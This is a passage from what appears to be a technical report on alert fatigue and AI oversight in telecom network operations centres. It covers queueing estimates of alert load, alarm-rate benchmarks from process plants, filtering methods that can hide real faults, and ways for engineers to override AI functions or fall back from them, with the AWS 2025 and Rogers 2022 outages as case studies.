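- It gives averages over a long period. At 14 alerts an hour, the queue would take days to build up to its average length, so an engineer who starts with an empty list would see shorter waits. An engineer who inherits a queue from the last shift may not.

The time it takes to handle an alert is also hard to predict. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, assume that every security alert takes equally long, and write that they know of no model proven in practice for estimating handling time. A network operator should use the times recorded in its own tickets.

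The model also assumes that the engineer takes alerts in order of arrival. If one alert in ten were urgent and went to the front, then at 14 alerts an hour, urgent alerts would wait about 4 minutes and all others about 62. A serious fault labelled low severity could therefore go unopened for an hour. With a second engineer working from the same list, the average wait for all alerts would fall from 56 minutes to about one.

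Hospital studies also link higher workload to fewer or slower responses. In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, 15 participants worked with default alarm limits and 15 with limits adjusted to the patient's condition. The adjusted limits produced fewer alarms, and the participants using them responded at a higher rate. Across all 30 participants, the response rate fell as perceived workload rose, with a correlation of −0.54. In the later video study by Bonafide and colleagues, nurses responded in 3.5 minutes when they had one patient and 10.6 minutes when they had more than two.

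Staffing may also explain some delays at the supercomputing facility. Attacks began more often outside working hours, but staff made most of their discoveries during working hours, especially between 8 and 10 a.m. In one case, Yang and colleagues found that the first alert arrived at 03:44, just after an attacker had taken over a server. By the time an analyst recognised the attack at 07:11, the tool had raised 1,101 alerts about it. The records do not show whether the analyst on duty was busy, doubted the alerts or had not seen them.

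### Interruption of other work

An alert can also harm the work it interrupts. An engineer halfway through a diagnosis has to remember which readings are normal, which causes those readings rule out and what to check next. After four minutes on another alert, the engineer may repeat a check or skip one. If a new window opens over the terminal while the engineer is typing a router command, the interruption could cause a mistake in the command as well as a delay.

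In the experiment with student pilots, performance on the tracking task improved as false alerts became more common and the pilots complied less. This is indirect evidence that responding to alerts had been taking attention away from the main task. Ignoring unreliable alerts can therefore be a sensible choice, except when an alert is real.

Most evidence from working hospitals comes from interviews and reviews. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared as they opened a patient's record for another purpose. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviewed 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors and classified the effects as negative in 30, positive in 14 and mixed in four. Interruption and extra workload were among the main complaints. These counts do not measure how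 many errors the interruptions caused.

The remedy is to time alerts better, even if their number stays the same. An alert about a total loss of service should interrupt whatever the engineer is doing. A forecast of congestion for tomorrow evening can wait until the engineer closes the current ticket, as long as the software releases it well before the deadline. In a larger team, one engineer can take incoming alerts while another finishes a diagnosis undisturbed.

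### Complaints and counted misses

Surveys show that many people feel overloaded by alerts. In a Forrester study of 2,303 security staff, which Yang and colleagues cite, 51% felt their team was overwhelmed. Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 security practitioners, of whom 12 agreed that most intrusion detection systems generate an overwhelming number of alerts and four disagreed. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites a study in which 93% of nurses reported that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. None of these figures measures how many real emergencies went unnoticed.

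Counting unanswered alerts comes closer to measuring missed failures, but most of those alerts may not have mattered. Healio's *Nurse response rate to monitor alarms low in hospital pediatric units* (2019) reports that nurses in one paediatric unit did not respond to 67% of monitor alarms. Nurses judged that the patient needed treatment in only 7% of the responses researchers observed. They may have been right to leave most of the other alarms unanswered, but the figures do not show how often they were wrong.

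People also misjudge alerts that they give their full attention. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of a security operations centre real alarms from their own workplace. The employees correctly judged whether the alarm indicated a real problem in 83% of cases.

Confirmed cases of people ignoring a correct alert come mostly from accounts of individual incidents. Alahmadi and colleagues recount that when attackers broke into the US retailer Target in 2013, a detection tool found their malware and a security team in Bangalore escalated the alarm, but staff in Minneapolis took no action. Reducing the number of alerts would not have prevented every missed attack. Yang and colleagues matched 11 successful attacks against network alerts and found that four could not have been detected from those alerts.

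Researchers have rarely tested remedies in working security centres either. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, reviewed 87 core studies and found that only a small subset had evidence from live operations. They propose two measures that a NOC could adopt. One is the share of alerts on which nobody made a decision, which points to lack of time. The other is the fall in accuracy during a shift:

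ΔQ(t) = Q(0) − Q(t)

Q(0) is the share of alerts that staff classify correctly at the start of the shift, and Q(t) is the share after t hours. The first measure needs only the alert log. The second needs someone to review a sample of closed alerts and determine which were real.

Published figures for telecom and cloud networks mostly measure volume. *Mitigating Alert Fatigue in Cloud Monitoring Systems* (Voutsas, Violos and Leivadeas, 2024) describes a medium-sized installation with 10 million measurements and 200 preset types of alert, any of which each machine could raise. Netdata, the monitoring company that supplied the paper's data, has observed that even experienced users come to ignore the most common alerts, though this observation does not show how many faults they miss.

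1Finity, a Fujitsu company that runs networks for other operators, reports handling over 250 million alarms and more than 100,000 incidents a year. That is about eight alarms a second, 11 incidents an hour and 2,500 alarms per incident. The figures are undated and self-reported, and 1Finity does not say how many engineers were on shift or how many faults they missed. No published study appears to have counted the real alerts that NOC engineers missed.

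### Alarm-rate benchmarks from process plants

Refineries, chemical plants and power stations have had numerical limits on alarms for decades. The two main sources are the ISA-18.2 standard and Publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association, now in its fourth edition as EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024). Emerson's *Alarm management by numbers*, a vendor's guide, gives typical targets and the levels at which a plant should act:

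| Measure for one operator | Target | Action needed |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per hour | Under 12 | Over 18 |
| Average alarms per 10 minutes | 1–2 | Over 3 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 5% |
| Share of alarms from the ten most frequent | From under 1% to about 5% | Over 20% |
| Share of alarms with high priority | About 5% | Over 15% |

EEMUA 191 sets a stricter target for steady operation. According to the control-system vendor ABB, it calls for less than one alarm every ten minutes on average, and fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset.

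An alarm flood begins when alarms arrive faster than the operator can manage them. IChemE's *Lead process safety metrics alarm rationalisation* gives more than ten alarms in ten minutes as an example. The flood ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. This lower threshold prevents the status from switching on and off when the rate hovers around ten.

The trade magazine Chemical Engineering attributes these limits largely to the practical experience of the companies on the committees. They do not come from experiments on how many alarms lead to a missed fault. Many plants have struggled to meet them. In a study of 37 refinery and petrochemical consoles, *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance Benchmarking* (2005) found that about a third averaged less than one alarm per ten minutes and about another quarter averaged between one and two.

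A NOC should compare these limits with the alerts that reach one engineer, not with the raw alarms from equipment. Even then, nobody appears to have tested whether 12 an hour is a safe limit for network engineers. Three differences make the limit uncertain:

- Handling time may differ. If an alarm takes a plant operator one minute, the queueing model gives an average wait of 15 seconds at 12 an hour. If an alert takes a network engineer four minutes, the wait is 16 minutes.
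- The limits apply to one operator, whereas engineers in a NOC often share a list and can help one another when alerts bunch together.
- A plant alarm usually has a documented response, while an AI alert about an unusual pattern may need an investigation first.

The flood threshold may be too high for the same reason. An engineer who needs four minutes per alert can handle two or three in ten minutes, so a backlog would form well before the tenth alert.

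An operator can instead choose the longest average wait it can accept and work backwards. Rearranging the queueing formula, with W in hours, gives

λ = μ² × W / (1 + μ × W)

An engineer who can handle 15 alerts an hour should receive about eight an hour to keep the average wait at five minutes. This is an upper limit because real alerts arrive in bursts.

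## How to reduce the alert load without hiding faults

An engineer who can handle about eight alerts an hour can't work through 200 alarms in ten minutes. Software has to remove or combine most of them first, and every method of doing so can hide a real fault.

### Five methods in order of processing

| Method | Input | Rule | Output | Fault it can hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing duplicates | Raw alarms | Merge alarms with the same equipment, type and cause | One alarm with a counter | A second fault that raises an identical alarm |
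| Holding back brief alarms | Alarms without duplicates | Wait, say, 60 seconds and drop the alarm if it clears | Alarms that last | A connection that keeps failing for a few seconds |
| Suppression during planned work | Remaining alarms and the works calendar | Hide alarms from the listed equipment until the work ends | Alarms that nobody expected | A fault that the work itself causes |
| Grouping by time and topology | Remaining alarms and the network map | Combine alarms that are close in time and connected on the map | Incidents | An unrelated fault nearby |
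| Learned ranking or filtering | Alarms or incidents, plus past data | Score each one, then hide or move down the low scores | A short list | A fault of a kind that people used to ignore |

The simplest rules run first so that grouping has less clutter to process, but an alarm deleted at one stage is missing from every later stage. *Every Alarm Has a Cause* (Mandarapu and Kunkunuru, 2026) describes a program that simulates alarm storms on maps of real networks and records the true cause of each alarm. Some of the simulated alarms never reach the NOC. When all of them did, three of the four diagnosis methods tested identified the right device 15 to 20 percentage points more often. Software should therefore hide alarms from the engineer's screen without deleting them, so that grouping and diagnosis can still use them.

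Removing duplicates is the safest method. *BSODiag* (2025), a paper on cloud server outages, describes how repeated reports of the same failures make the critical ones hard to find. Software is more likely to hide a fault when it merges alarms that are only similar. Yu, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *AlertGuardian*, compared several filters on alerts from a large internet company. One filter, which dropped any alert that resembled another from the previous minute, removed 87% to 88% of alerts, including some critical ones. Requiring an exact match on equipment, type and cause avoids most of these losses, provided that the alarm reappears when its severity rises.

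A hold-back timer, which suppresses alerts for faults that clear within a set time, should be paired with a counter of repeated failures. A link that fails for 20 seconds every ten minutes is down for 48 minutes a day, yet a 60-second timer would hide all 144 failures. The software should raise one alert after, say, the fifth failure in an hour. A total loss of service should raise an alert immediately.

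Changes to equipment cause many outages, and suppression during planned work silences alarms while people are making those changes. Engineers seem to distrust time-based rules. At the company that Yu and colleagues studied, engineers accepted 80% to 83% of an AI's proposals to merge duplicate alert rules, but only 7.5% to 14% of its time-based proposals, such as silencing alerts during maintenance. Yu and colleagues explain that time conditions often go wrong when workloads vary. A suppression window should cover only the equipment and alarm types that the work will affect. Any alarm still active when the window closes should go to the engineer.

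Grouping helps most in storms. Mandarapu and Kunkunuru also examined 34,838 real alarms that Huawei released for a research competition. Starting a new group whenever 60 seconds pass without an alarm reduces these to 21,427 groups, only 38% fewer, and 71% of the groups contain a single alarm. Grouping also produces mistakes, and the simulated storms deliberately include some. In one test set, three of the 40 incidents contained only unrelated alarms.

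Learned filters usually reproduce how people handled earlier alerts. According to *Adaptive Alarm Threshold Prediction in 4G Mobile Networks* (2026), Asres and colleagues used past telecom alarms to predict which new ones would lead to a trouble ticket. *CORTEX* (2025) describes AACT, a security system that closes harmless alerts by imitating analysts' actions. Both approaches can repeat human mistakes, because an alarm that engineers wrongly ignored looks like a harmless one in the training data.

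Yu and colleagues built a filter that doesn't need human labels. It adds an artificial alert that fires every minute, then hides the real alerts that tend to appear alongside it, because an alert that is always active usually means nothing. But a splice that has been deteriorating for weeks could also keep an alert active all the time.

### A storm of 200 alarms

In this invented storm, a power failure shuts down a hub, a building whose routers connect 30 base stations and several business customers to the rest of the network. Without power, the hub can't report its own failure, so every alarm comes from other equipment. The NOC receives 200 alarms in ten minutes, including some from unrelated places.

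| Stage | What the software does | What is left |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | Merges 62 repeats into earlier alarms | 138 alarms |
| Brief alarms | Holds back 24 that clear within 60 seconds | 114 alarms |
| Planned work | Hides 18 from a site where a crew is replacing a router | 96 alarms |
| Grouping | Combines alarms by time and topology | 5 incidents |
| Ranking | Moves two minor server notices to a lower list | 3 incidents |

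The main list shows three incidents. The largest, titled "Hub site silent", contains 87 alarms. The other two are a failed card in a distant exchange, with five alarms, and a faulty business line, with two.

One of the 87 alarms reports a high temperature in a router in the next town, where the cooling has failed for a reason unrelated to the power failure at the hub. The router connects directly to the hub, and its alarm arrived two minutes after the power failure, so the alarm met both grouping conditions. Neither condition tests whether a power failure at the hub could overheat a router in another building. The router now carries traffic that used to pass through the hub, so many more customers will lose service if it shuts down.

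The software has cut the engineer's list by 98.5%, from 200 alarms to three incidents, but it has also hidden one of the four faults that need repair.

Adding a third grouping condition, that the suspected cause must be able to produce the alarm, would have exposed the cooling fault. The incident would then show "86 alarms explained, 1 not explained", with the temperature alarm on its own line. This condition can't separate two faults that produce the same alarms. If one of the 30 base stations also has a broken radio unit, the software will still attribute its silence to the hub failure. The software should therefore open a new incident for any alarm that hasn't cleared about ten minutes after the hub regains power.

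### How many real faults the filters lose

A filter that hides everything achieves a 100% reduction. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), which tests AI that sorts security alerts, therefore reads two measures together. For a NOC they become:

- miss rate = real faults hidden / all real faults
- load = alerts shown / all alerts

Suppliers may prefer a third measure, the share of hidden alerts that were harmless. This share can be high even when the filter hides many of the real alerts. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 alerts are real and a filter hides 9,000, including 20 real ones. Then 99.8% of the hidden alerts are harmless, but the filter has hidden a fifth of the real ones.

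The earlier work by Voutsas and colleagues shows how hard it can be to find the miss rate in a published result. They trained a filter on 150,000 alerts from the monitoring company Netdata, with separate models for users at different experience levels. On 75,000 later alerts, it predicted with 93.9% accuracy whether a user would click. On 200 alerts that Netdata's engineers labelled, accuracy was 82.6%.

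Clicks show only which alerts interested users, so the study doesn't count the faults the filter would have hidden. The engineers played roles such as network administrator and ignored alerts outside their role, even critical ones. The paper also defines a "positive" result in two contradictory ways, so the filter would have hidden either about 3% or about 11% of the later alerts that users opened, depending on which definition applies.

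Yu and colleagues used a better standard, the alerts that engineers had linked to incidents. Their filter removed 93.8% to 95.5% of alerts across four cloud systems. On one gaming platform, it cut daily alerts from 300,000 to about 15,000, with an F1 score of 0.92 for critical alerts. That score combines precision with the share of critical alerts kept. If the two were equal, the filter lost 8% of critical alerts. The most it could have lost with that score is 15%.

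An incident usually raises several alerts, so the filter may have removed every alert for only a few incidents, or for none. Operators should ask suppliers how many incidents lost all their alerts. The platform's average recovery time fell from 156 minutes to 21 after the company introduced the filter and AI-written summaries, but the comparison had no control group, and the average can't include faults that nobody noticed.

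A 95% reduction still left about 600 alerts an hour on that platform, far too many for one engineer. The company uses a language model to combine them further and decide which need action.

A NOC should probably set a maximum miss rate for its alert filter and accept whatever reduction in alerts follows. If too many alerts remain, the operator can add staff or repair the equipment that causes them. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* instead defines the aim of filtering as the lowest possible miss rate, provided that the filter hides at least a target share of alerts. This guarantees a reduction in alerts but sets no limit on missed faults.

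### An attention budget for the AI

An AI function can also interrupt engineers to warn that it may be about to fail. An operator can manage these warnings with an attention budget, limiting how many the AI can send and scoring it on whether they come before its failures.

Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, tested this idea in a competition. AI agents ran a simulated power grid for 24 separate weeks while a simulated opponent disconnected lines. An agent failed when some customers lost power. It could warn an operator beforehand, though the operator existed only as a budget:

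- Each warning cost one point, and an agent with less than one point could not send any.
- The agent regained 1.5 points a day, up to a maximum of three.

A week without a failure earned 100 points, and a failure without a valid warning cost 200. A warning was valid if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure, which left time to study the problem. If m is the number of minutes between the warning and the failure, the published formula is

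score = 100 × (1 − |35 − m| / 25) × F

F is 1 if the warning named the right one of three areas of the grid and 0.67 if it did not. The best possible warning therefore came 35 minutes ahead and named the right area. The reported scores fit a version that squares the fraction, which is more lenient about timing. Warnings made up 30% of an agent's total score, and the cost of running the grid made up the rest.

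The two best agents each got through 16 of the 24 weeks. The winner gave a valid warning before five of its eight failures, and the runner-up before four of its eight. Working back from the squared formula shows that eight of those nine warnings named the wrong area.

The winner also sent fewer warnings, 0.63 a day compared with 0.78 for the runner-up, and had too few points to send another only 1.5% of the time, compared with 10%. In one week the runner-up used its last point on a warning 75 minutes before the failure, which was too early to count, and could not warn again.

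Marot and colleagues also tested a simple rule that sends a warning when one line is out of service and another is overloaded. The rule gave a successful warning in 14 of 24 month-long scenarios for an agent that took no action, but in only 10 for an agent that worked to relieve overloads. The second agent often solved the problem after the rule had used a point to warn about it. Simulating the loss of further lines raised the counts to 21 and 13. A capable agent's failures may therefore be harder to predict than a simple one's.

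A telecom version would need several changes:

- **Time to warn.** An overloaded power line may stay in service for 15 minutes before it disconnects, but a cut cable gives no notice. A budget that rewards early warning suits slow problems such as congestion or failing batteries. For these, the best time depends on the repair. Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, in *Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Network Infrastructures*, define the "last time to decide" as the deadline minus the time the action needs. If a site's batteries last until 06:00 and a generator takes an hour to arrive, someone has to decide by 05:00.
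- **A definition of failure.** In the competition, a failure ended the scenario. An AI in a NOC can suggest wrong causes for weeks without any such event. The operator could count a failure whenever service worsens after the AI's change or an engineer reverses it.
- **A shared budget.** The competition had one agent per operator, whereas a NOC may use AI from several suppliers. Separate budgets could each look reasonable and still overload the same engineer.
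- **A cost for false warnings.** An agent that survived the week scored 100 however many needless warnings it had sent. A NOC should also subtract points for each one.
- **Urgent exceptions.** An empty budget should never block a warning that customers are losing service. The software can let it through and record the overspending for later review.

### Safeguards against hidden faults

Alerts about the AI's own failures should bypass all five methods. In the hub storm, a notice that a data feed had stopped would look like one more symptom and could be hidden in the 87-alarm incident. The status panel should send such alerts directly to a reserved area of the screen.

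A few types of ordinary alarm must also be protected from suppression, such as those for the loss of emergency calls, fire or overheating at a site, and the loss of a major route's last spare path. The software may still merge exact repeats and show which incident an alarm might belong to, but each protected alarm keeps its own line. This would have exposed the cooling fault even with the original grouping rule.

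The screen should also show how many alarms the software is hiding and why. Voutsas and colleagues propose putting low-scoring alerts behind a button that displays their number. In the storm, the button might show "104 hidden: 62 duplicates, 24 brief, 18 planned work (usual for this hour: 30)". A sudden rise in the number could mean a storm or a faulty rule, and a fall to zero could mean the filter has stopped.

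Random audits of hidden alarms estimate what share of them indicate real faults, but small audits provide little assurance. Suppose the software hides 10,000 alarms a day and someone checks 100 of them without finding a real fault. The true share could still be as high as about 3%, or 300 alarms a day. (If a sample of n contains no cases, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is roughly 3/n.) After 30 days with the same result, the limit falls to 0.1%, or ten alarms a day. It takes less work to start with the faults that customers or service tests revealed first and search the hidden alarms for earlier ones about the same faults. Each match confirms that the software hid an alarm about a real fault.

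Auditors also make mistakes. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) modelled the handling of security alerts. In its model, having humans review every alert instead of a small share cut the false-alarm rate from 12.6% to 0.7%, but it also cut detection of real attacks from 97.1% to 88.5%, because reviewers are assumed to be right only 90% of the time. NOC auditors can do better by reviewing alarms a day later, when they can see what happened to the equipment.

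The software should end each alert suppression after a few days unless someone renews it and gives a reason. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of security detection rules, reports that exclusions written to silence false alerts accumulate and persist. It distinguishes dismissing an alert from permanently narrowing the rule that produced it. An engineer who silences a noisy alarm during a night shift may only want it quiet until morning.

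Finally, engineers need a simple display for alarm floods that doesn't depend on a learned model. It could show the earliest critical alarms in order of arrival, all protected alarms and a list of sites that have gone silent. In Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's simulation of 200 incidents, choosing the device with the earliest critical alarm identified the faulty one 65% of the time, compared with 62.5% for a language model with access to the network map and 60% for one without it. The simulation may overstate the rule's accuracy by marking the original fault as critical more reliably than real equipment does. The rule also failed in all 12 power failures because a site without power raises no alarm, so the display needs the list of silent sites.

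### Keeping the protected class small

One objection is that the protected class, the alerts that the software is not allowed to hide, will grow. After every outage in which someone missed an alarm, a manager will want to protect that type of alarm, and nobody will want to take responsibility for removing a type. If 60 protected types each produce one alert a week, an engineer sees one about every three hours. With 600 types, the engineer sees 3.6 an hour, nearly half of what one engineer can handle.

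The best defence is to limit how many alerts the class may produce, as well as how many types it contains. An operator could cap protected alarms at 5% of an engineer's alerts, the share process plants aim for with high-priority alarms. At eight alerts an hour, that is about three protected alarms per eight-hour shift. If protected alarms exceed the limit over a month, the team has to remove a type, narrow its definition or repair the equipment that keeps triggering it. The limit applies to the monthly average, so it never blocks an alarm during a storm.

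An alarm type should also meet three conditions to enter the protected class: delay would cause serious harm, the engineer can act on the alarm, and no other protected alarm would reveal the same fault. Many alarms that people miss in an outage fail the last condition. For example, the alarms for the 30 silent base stations in the hub storm don't each need protection if the alarm for the loss of the hub is already protected.

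Limiting the number of protected alarms leaves out some that will matter later. Those alarms still go through the ordinary filters, and the audits show how often the filters hide them. If the audits keep finding the same type of alarm among the hidden faults, that is a better reason to protect it than the memory of the last outage.

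## How engineers override the AI and return to non-AI functions

When an alert shows that the AI is doing harm, the engineer has to stop the harm without losing the AI's useful work. An override is a human decision to reject, reverse or stop what the AI proposes or does. It can apply to one suggestion or to a function that adjusts the whole network. If the only control turns off every AI function at once, engineers will probably hesitate to use it until the damage is obvious.

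### Five kinds of override

In the earlier example, an AI handover tuner changed a threshold at 14:10 and cell 4417-2 began to drop calls. An engineer might want any of five overrides, depending on the evidence. The speeds below are estimates and assume the control is already on the screen.

| Override | Scope | Speed | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject a suggestion | One proposed cause or change | Seconds | The fault remains, and the AI may suggest the same thing again |
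| Undo an action | One change that the AI has made | Seconds to minutes | It may clash with later changes, and the AI may repeat the action |
| Pause the function | All further changes by the AI in a chosen area | Seconds | The last settings stay in place, including wrong ones, and nothing adapts to new traffic |
| Restore an earlier model | All further outputs wherever the new model runs | Minutes if the old model is still loaded, otherwise longer | The network loses the new model's improvements, and the old model may no longer fit |
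| Switch to the non-AI function | The whole job in a chosen area | Seconds to hours | Service usually becomes less efficient, and engineers may get more work |

Pausing the tuner leaves the faulty threshold in place, so calls keep dropping. Undoing the change restores the previous threshold, but the tuner may change it again a few minutes later, so engineers need to do both for cell 4417-2.

Undoing one change can also disrupt others that the AI made with it. For example, a phone moves from one cell to the next at one threshold and back at another, and the AI may have adjusted both thresholds. If the engineer restores only one, phones near the boundary may bounce between the two cells. The log should group related changes and let the engineer reverse them together. Some actions cannot be undone. If an agent restarts a router, the engineer cannot restore the calls that the restart cut off.

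Rolling the tuner back from version 5.2 to 5.1 helps if the update caused the problem, but not if a data feed is wrong, because both versions read the same feed. When the inputs are suspect or nobody knows the cause, the non-AI function is the better choice, as long as it has its own data.

An engineer should normally start with the narrowest override that stops the harm and widen it if the same problem appears elsewhere. But if a problem is spreading faster than anyone can list the affected cells, it makes sense to pause the function across the region first and narrow the pause later.

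### Activation, deactivation and fallback in 3GPP

3GPP provides for overrides at two levels. Operators use the management system to control AI functions over minutes or hours, while base stations and phones exchange signals that can switch an AI feature on or off much faster.

Clause 6.5.4 of ETSI's edition of TS 28.105 covers the management level for three radio functions: saving energy, balancing load and steering phones between cells. It recommends that an authorised user be able to activate and deactivate the AI, and to supply a policy so that the system does this automatically under conditions the operator has chosen. Both provisions use "should", whereas the monitoring capabilities in clause 6.5.1 use "shall". Neither sets a time limit or requires a check on whatever takes over from the AI. Operators should put both controls, a time limit and this check in their contracts.

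In clause 6.5.6 of the specification, an operator finds that a model is underperforming and, without interrupting service, either runs the network without it or returns to an earlier model that did better. Clause 6.5.2 recommends letting the user request a specific model version and suspend or cancel an update. Under clause 6.5.7, the system can report why a model produced an output, which helps the user decide whether to deactivate the model. For models that learn by trial and error, the specification recommends letting the operator limit which settings they may try during training and which equipment they may affect.

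At the radio level, *An Overview of the 3GPP Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Lin, 2023) describes two ways to control an AI model that runs in a phone. In the first, the network turns a feature such as beam prediction on or off but may not know which model in the phone provides it. In the second, each model has an identifier, and both the network and the phone can select a model, switch to another or fall back from it. An operator that can control only the feature may be able to turn it off but not request an earlier model.

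According to Lin, the 3GPP study also worked from the principle that an AI feature must perform at least as well as the non-AI operation it replaces. Operators can reasonably use the same principle to decide when to fall back, switching the AI off if it performs worse than the non-AI method under the same conditions.

Huang and colleagues propose a split between a fast controller at the base station and a slower management system. 3GPP itself does not tie every management action to one speed. Huang and colleagues note that phones typically report radio conditions every 40 to 160 milliseconds. In the 30 seconds an engineer might spend reading a detailed alert, one phone sends about 190 to 750 reports, so a person can't supervise a model working at that speed in real time.

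### What a late correction is worth

An override takes effect some time after the decision to use it. *Toward a Layer-2 Trigger for AI/ML Lifecycle Management in 6G* (Kumar, 2026) uses a simulation to measure how much this delay reduces the value of a correction.

The simulation reduces a radio cell to two quantities, a service shortfall and a stand-in for interference. A controller tries to keep them within bounds. At the moment a new controller takes over, the cell also starts to behave differently, so a controller that did well before may now do badly. Kumar trained 150 candidate controllers of deliberately uneven quality, ran each with 20 different patterns of random noise, and compared three strategies:

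- **Hard cutover:** the new controller takes over completely and stays in charge.
- **Threshold rollback:** the cell leaves the new controller when a service measurement crosses a limit.
- **Gradual blending:** the cell mixes the new controller with the trusted old one and reduces the new one's share when the cell seems to become unstable.

Kumar then delayed only the corrective commands, by 0 to 40 simulation steps. The score is the total service deficit after the change, so lower is better.

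| Strategy | Deficit with no delay | Deficit with a delay of 5 steps | Improvement on hard cutover at 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard cutover | 47.02 | 47.02 | None |
| Threshold rollback | 20.53 | 46.29 | 2% |
| Gradual blending | 7.57 | 34.97 | 26% |

With no delay, rollback removed more than half of the deficit and blending removed 84% of it. A delay of five steps made rollback almost worthless. Blending lost its value more slowly. Its deficit was 41.26 at ten steps and 44.38 at 40, the latter only 5.6% better than making no correction. At delays of eight steps or more, blending had no clear advantage once the cell had settled, so its remaining benefit probably came from the period just after the change.

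Kumar does not say how long a simulation step would last in real time. Five steps would take 50 milliseconds if a real controller acted every 10 milliseconds, too short for any engineer to respond, but 75 minutes if it acted every 15 minutes. The results therefore can't be used to set a time limit for a real network. The experiment also did not test a return to a non-AI function, because the trusted old controller was itself learned, and no human took part. Still, given these results, it is unsafe to assume that a correct override will work if it arrives late.

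The 3GPP work items that Kumar reviewed include switching and fallback but set no maximum time for either to take effect. Kumar proposes measuring how quickly each kind of correction must take effect, and adding a faster command only where the existing signalling can't meet that limit. Kumar doesn't claim that the existing signalling is too slow.

Timing also matters for models with two halves, such as an encoder in the phone that compresses radio reports and a decoder in the base station that reconstructs them. If only one half changes, the decoder may receive reports from an encoder it was not meant to work with. Kumar proposes that both halves either change together or enter a known recovery state. An engineer who orders a fallback for such a model should see one control for the pair.

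### Fallbacks that cannot wait for an engineer

A person can order a fallback in time only if

detection + waiting + decision + switching < time until serious harm

At eight alerts an hour, an ordinary alert waits about five minutes for an engineer, who needs another four to handle it, so the fallback starts roughly nine minutes after detection. Moving the alert to the front of the queue might cut this to two or three minutes. A failure needs an automatic fallback if it can do serious harm sooner than that or could cut engineers off from the equipment.

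People still control an automatic fallback, but they do so by writing its conditions in advance. For the handover tuner, the rule might read:

> If a cell drops more than 5% of calls for two minutes within an hour of an AI change, the system should restore the previous settings, pause the AI in that cell and tell the engineer on shift. If more than 20 cells in a region meet this condition within ten minutes, the system should stop further automatic fallbacks there and call an engineer immediately.

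The limit of 20 cells protects against a faulty measurement. If 200 cells seem to fail at once, the AI may have a bad update, or the system that counts dropped calls may be wrong. Switching all 200 would be right if the update is bad but harmful if the count is wrong. For an AI function that can cut off service across a region, the operator may prefer that every cell falls back by default and an engineer reviews it afterwards.

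Each piece of equipment should also be able to return to non-AI functions without being sent a command. Kumar recommends that every node keep a defined non-AI mode that it can enter on a timeout, because the link that would carry the command may be what has failed.

### How AWS switched off its own automation in 2025

No operator appears to have published a detailed account of an outage in which an AI agent changed a live telecom network. Companies have little reason to publicise such cases, so the lack of accounts is weak evidence that they don't happen. Two official accounts of outages that didn't involve AI are more useful. In one, engineers had to switch off automation, and in the other, they could no longer reach the network.

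*Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes a failure at AWS, Amazon's cloud company, on 19 and 20 October 2025. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services rely on. Computers find it through DNS, which translates names into network addresses, and AWS keeps those addresses current with conventional automation. One program writes plans for which addresses to use, and three copies of another program apply them.

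The failure began with a coincidence of timing:

1. One copy confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. Another copy applied a much newer plan.
3. The delayed copy overwrote the newer plan with its old one, because its earlier check was now out of date.
4. The other copy's clean-up process deleted the old plan, and with it every address for the database in that region.

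The automation could not repair the damage because the deletion had left it unable to apply any new plan. Engineers identified the DNS problem after 50 minutes and finished restoring all the records at 2:25 a.m., two hours and 37 minutes after the start. AWS then disabled this automation worldwide until it could fix the timing error and add new protections against applying wrong plans.

An undo button could cause the same error as the delayed program. If an engineer opens a change record at 14:20 and presses "restore" at 14:40, the old setting may overwrite a correction that a colleague made in between. The software has to check the current setting again immediately before restoring the old one.

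Later that morning AWS had to stop a second automatic process. Its load balancers, which spread traffic across servers, remove equipment that fails a health check. New servers were entering service before their network settings had arrived, so some healthy equipment failed its checks and the load balancers removed it. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. Engineers disabled automatic failover at 9:36, which brought the healthy equipment back and ended the connection errors. They re-enabled it at 2:09 p.m., shortly after the servers' systems recovered.

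The main danger of automatic fallback is that a faulty check can switch off something that works. AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove in this way. The cap of 20 cells in the handover rule has the same purpose.

AWS designed its support site to bypass an account system if that system stopped responding successfully. During the outage the system returned invalid data, so the bypass did not start, and customers could not manage support cases for almost three hours. Similarly, a fallback that starts only when the AI stops responding would not start if the AI produced nonsense on time, so it needs to test whether the output is plausible.

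Bringing systems back was difficult too. The software that manages AWS's servers holds a short-term lease on each one and must keep renewing it. Many leases expired while the database was down. When the database returned, the software tried to renew so many that the attempts timed out, and the retries added to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers limited the incoming work and restarted selected machines, and had restored all the leases about three hours after the database recovered. A NOC that returns hundreds of cells to an AI function should likewise do it in stages.

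### How Rogers lost access to its network in 2022

Engineers can override an AI only if their commands reach it. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent report for Canada's telecom regulator, describes Rogers engineers losing that ability.

On 8 July 2022, staff at Rogers deleted a filter from some routers while tidying their configuration. Without the filter, the core routers received more routing information than they could handle. They had no overload protection and crashed within minutes. More than 12 million customers lost service. Mobile, home phone, internet and emergency calls depended on the same core. Full restoration took 26 hours.

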